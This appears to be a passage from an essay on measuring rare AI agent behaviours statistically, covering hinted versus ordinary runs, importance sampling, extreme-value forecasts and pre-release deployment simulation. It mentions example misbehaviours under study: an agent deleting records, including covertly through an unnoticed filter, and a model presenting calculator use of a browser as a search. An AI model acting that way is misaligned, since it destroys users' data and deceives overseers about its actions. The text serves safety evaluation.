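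The evaluator can check the assumption for approaches that occur in both sets. If it holds, the 40 ordinary runs should contain about 0.7 failures among the A runs and 1.2 among the B runs. Six or more failures in total would then have a probability below 1%, so they would be good evidence against the assumption. Fewer failures wouldn't confirm it. Four ordinary runs of B would all succeed 24% of the time even if B failed 30% of the time. Reliably detecting that ordinary A runs fail 5% of the time rather than 2% takes nearly 600 runs of A in each set.

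This check matters most for C, but it is impossible there because no ordinary runs used C. As an approximation, the evaluator can look for a natural change to the prompt that makes the agent occasionally choose C without a hint, and compare those runs with the hinted ones. The evaluator can also remove the hints from the trajectories and ask a judge to tell hinted runs of A from ordinary ones. If the judge does much better than chance, the evaluator should find out what distinguishes the hinted runs and whether it could affect their success.

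The most direct evidence on this problem comes from short responses. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. That was enough to collect hundreds of natural examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000 responses, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They then made these behaviours common by giving the model special instructions, altering its internal activations or training it further, and compared the results with the natural examples.

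None of the methods both used little compute and stayed faithful to the model's ordinary behaviour. In one task, a user asks what "get sandbagged" means. When the model swore without any intervention, it did so while trying to explain the phrase. In the example where an instruction chosen from many candidates was added, the model insulted the user. In the example where its activations were altered, it produced mostly gibberish.

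Xun and colleagues measured the mismatch by dividing a response's probability among the artificial examples by its probability among the natural ones, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio. For the instruction in this task, the average was about 25, so a typical response was e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as likely among the artificial examples. This is less extreme than it sounds, because responses had up to 50 tokens, and a factor of 1.65 per token over that length produces the same ratio. The measure also compares exact text, and two sets of agent runs could differ greatly in wording but have the same failure rate. The experiment therefore gives a reason to check hinted runs but doesn't show that their failure rates are wrong.

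The mismatch fell when Xun and colleagues mixed the altered model's predictions with the original model's for the first part of a response and let the original model finish it. Similarly, an evaluator could show the agent its hint only until it commits to an approach, then delete the hint from the prompt. Nobody has tested whether this makes hinted agent runs more like ordinary ones.

### Weighting altered runs by their probability

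An evaluator who can read a model's token probabilities can use importance sampling to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary runs, without assuming that altered runs are typical. The evaluator draws runs from an altered model that shows the behaviour often and gives each run x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the ordinary model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the total weight of the runs that show the behaviour, divided by the number of all runs. If the altered agent deletes records in half its runs, and each of those runs is 500 times less likely under the ordinary model, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/500, or one in 1,000.

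Angell and colleagues made models less safe by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, then applied these weights. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The method fails if the altered model rarely produces a form that the behaviour often takes in the ordinary model. Suppose the ordinary agent deletes records openly in one run in 10,000 and through an unnoticed filter in nine runs in 10,000. The altered agent deletes them openly in half its runs but uses the filter in only one run in 10,000. About 99 out of every 100 sets of 100 altered runs will include no filtered deletions, and their estimates will be about a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining set, the filtered run has a weight of 9, which makes the estimate about 90 times too high.

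Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. Their method trains the altered model to produce the event while limiting how far it moves from the original and how uneven the weights become. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On GPT-2, for events in this range, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average.

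Yang and colleagues developed the method with agents in mind, but tested it on text from GPT-2 and a model with 2.6 billion parameters. The method is harder to apply to long runs because a run's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 10,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 10⁴³. Outside evaluators often can't use the method because it requires the ordinary model's probability for text that another model wrote.

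### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes their method as suited to predicting when failures will emerge at scale, not to measuring the probability of one particular event.

For each query, they calculate the probability that a response shows the behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggest that for large n

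−ln Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−b)

with constants b and c that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, it is 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, but an evaluator who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably never have seen it.

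Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They rely on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, and they depend heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

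Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer directly and used it in similar forecasts. They fitted their model to 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and its predictions for the rest were close to the observed values. This was an easier test, because the remaining set was only about twice as large as the one used for fitting, and a random split can put rewordings of the same request in both.

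These forecasts extrapolate over queries, so they can't turn forty runs of one task into an estimate for a million runs of it. To use them, an evaluator of agents would need many tasks or many versions of the prompt, with a separate probability for each.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of how often a model misbehaves against what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates in real traffic after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5.

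Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts from the random sample with results from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both sets of prompts came from real users and differed only in how they were selected. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. This supports the objection to using deliberately difficult or varied tests to estimate frequency.

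For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates hardly changed. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked.

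It is especially hard to give agents realistic environments because their actions depend on files and websites that change. OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools for coding agents, based on 120,000 trajectories from its own employees. When that model had access to the original run, the code and a database of earlier tool responses, a judge could barely distinguish the simulations from real runs. Even so, the company doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

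### What to report

Published results often leave out the numbers a reader needs. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on each other.

| Purpose | Runs to use | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
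| Estimate how often something happens on a task | Ordinary | Occurrences, number of runs, an interval, and the prompt, model version, scaffold and sampling settings |
| Measure consistency | Ordinary | Success rate, how often two runs have different outcomes, and the tally of approaches |
| Search for a rare behaviour | Hinted or otherwise varied, plus ordinary | The search method, whether any hint mentioned the behaviour, examples, and how often the search finds the behaviour in an agent known to have it |
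| Find out which approaches are dangerous | Ordinary and hinted | Shares, failure rates by approach, the weighted estimate, the limit for absent approaches, and any comparison of hinted with ordinary runs |
| Get at least one success | Any | Number of runs, how they were varied, and how the successful one was recognised |
| Forecast behaviour after release | Ordinary, on a representative sample of real tasks | The forecast, fixed before release, and the observed rate afterwards |

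An evaluator who draws conclusions about tasks in general should also report the effective sample size. Hinted and ordinary runs need separate totals, because a reader can't recover either group's rate from a pooled one.

Readers may take a negative result such as "The agent didn't delete any records" to mean that it never does. For the hospital agent, an evaluator could instead write: "In 40 ordinary runs at temperature 1, the agent deleted no records, so the rate for this prompt could be as high as 7%. In 20 further runs with hints that didn't mention deletion, it deleted records twice. We don't know how often it would do so without hints."
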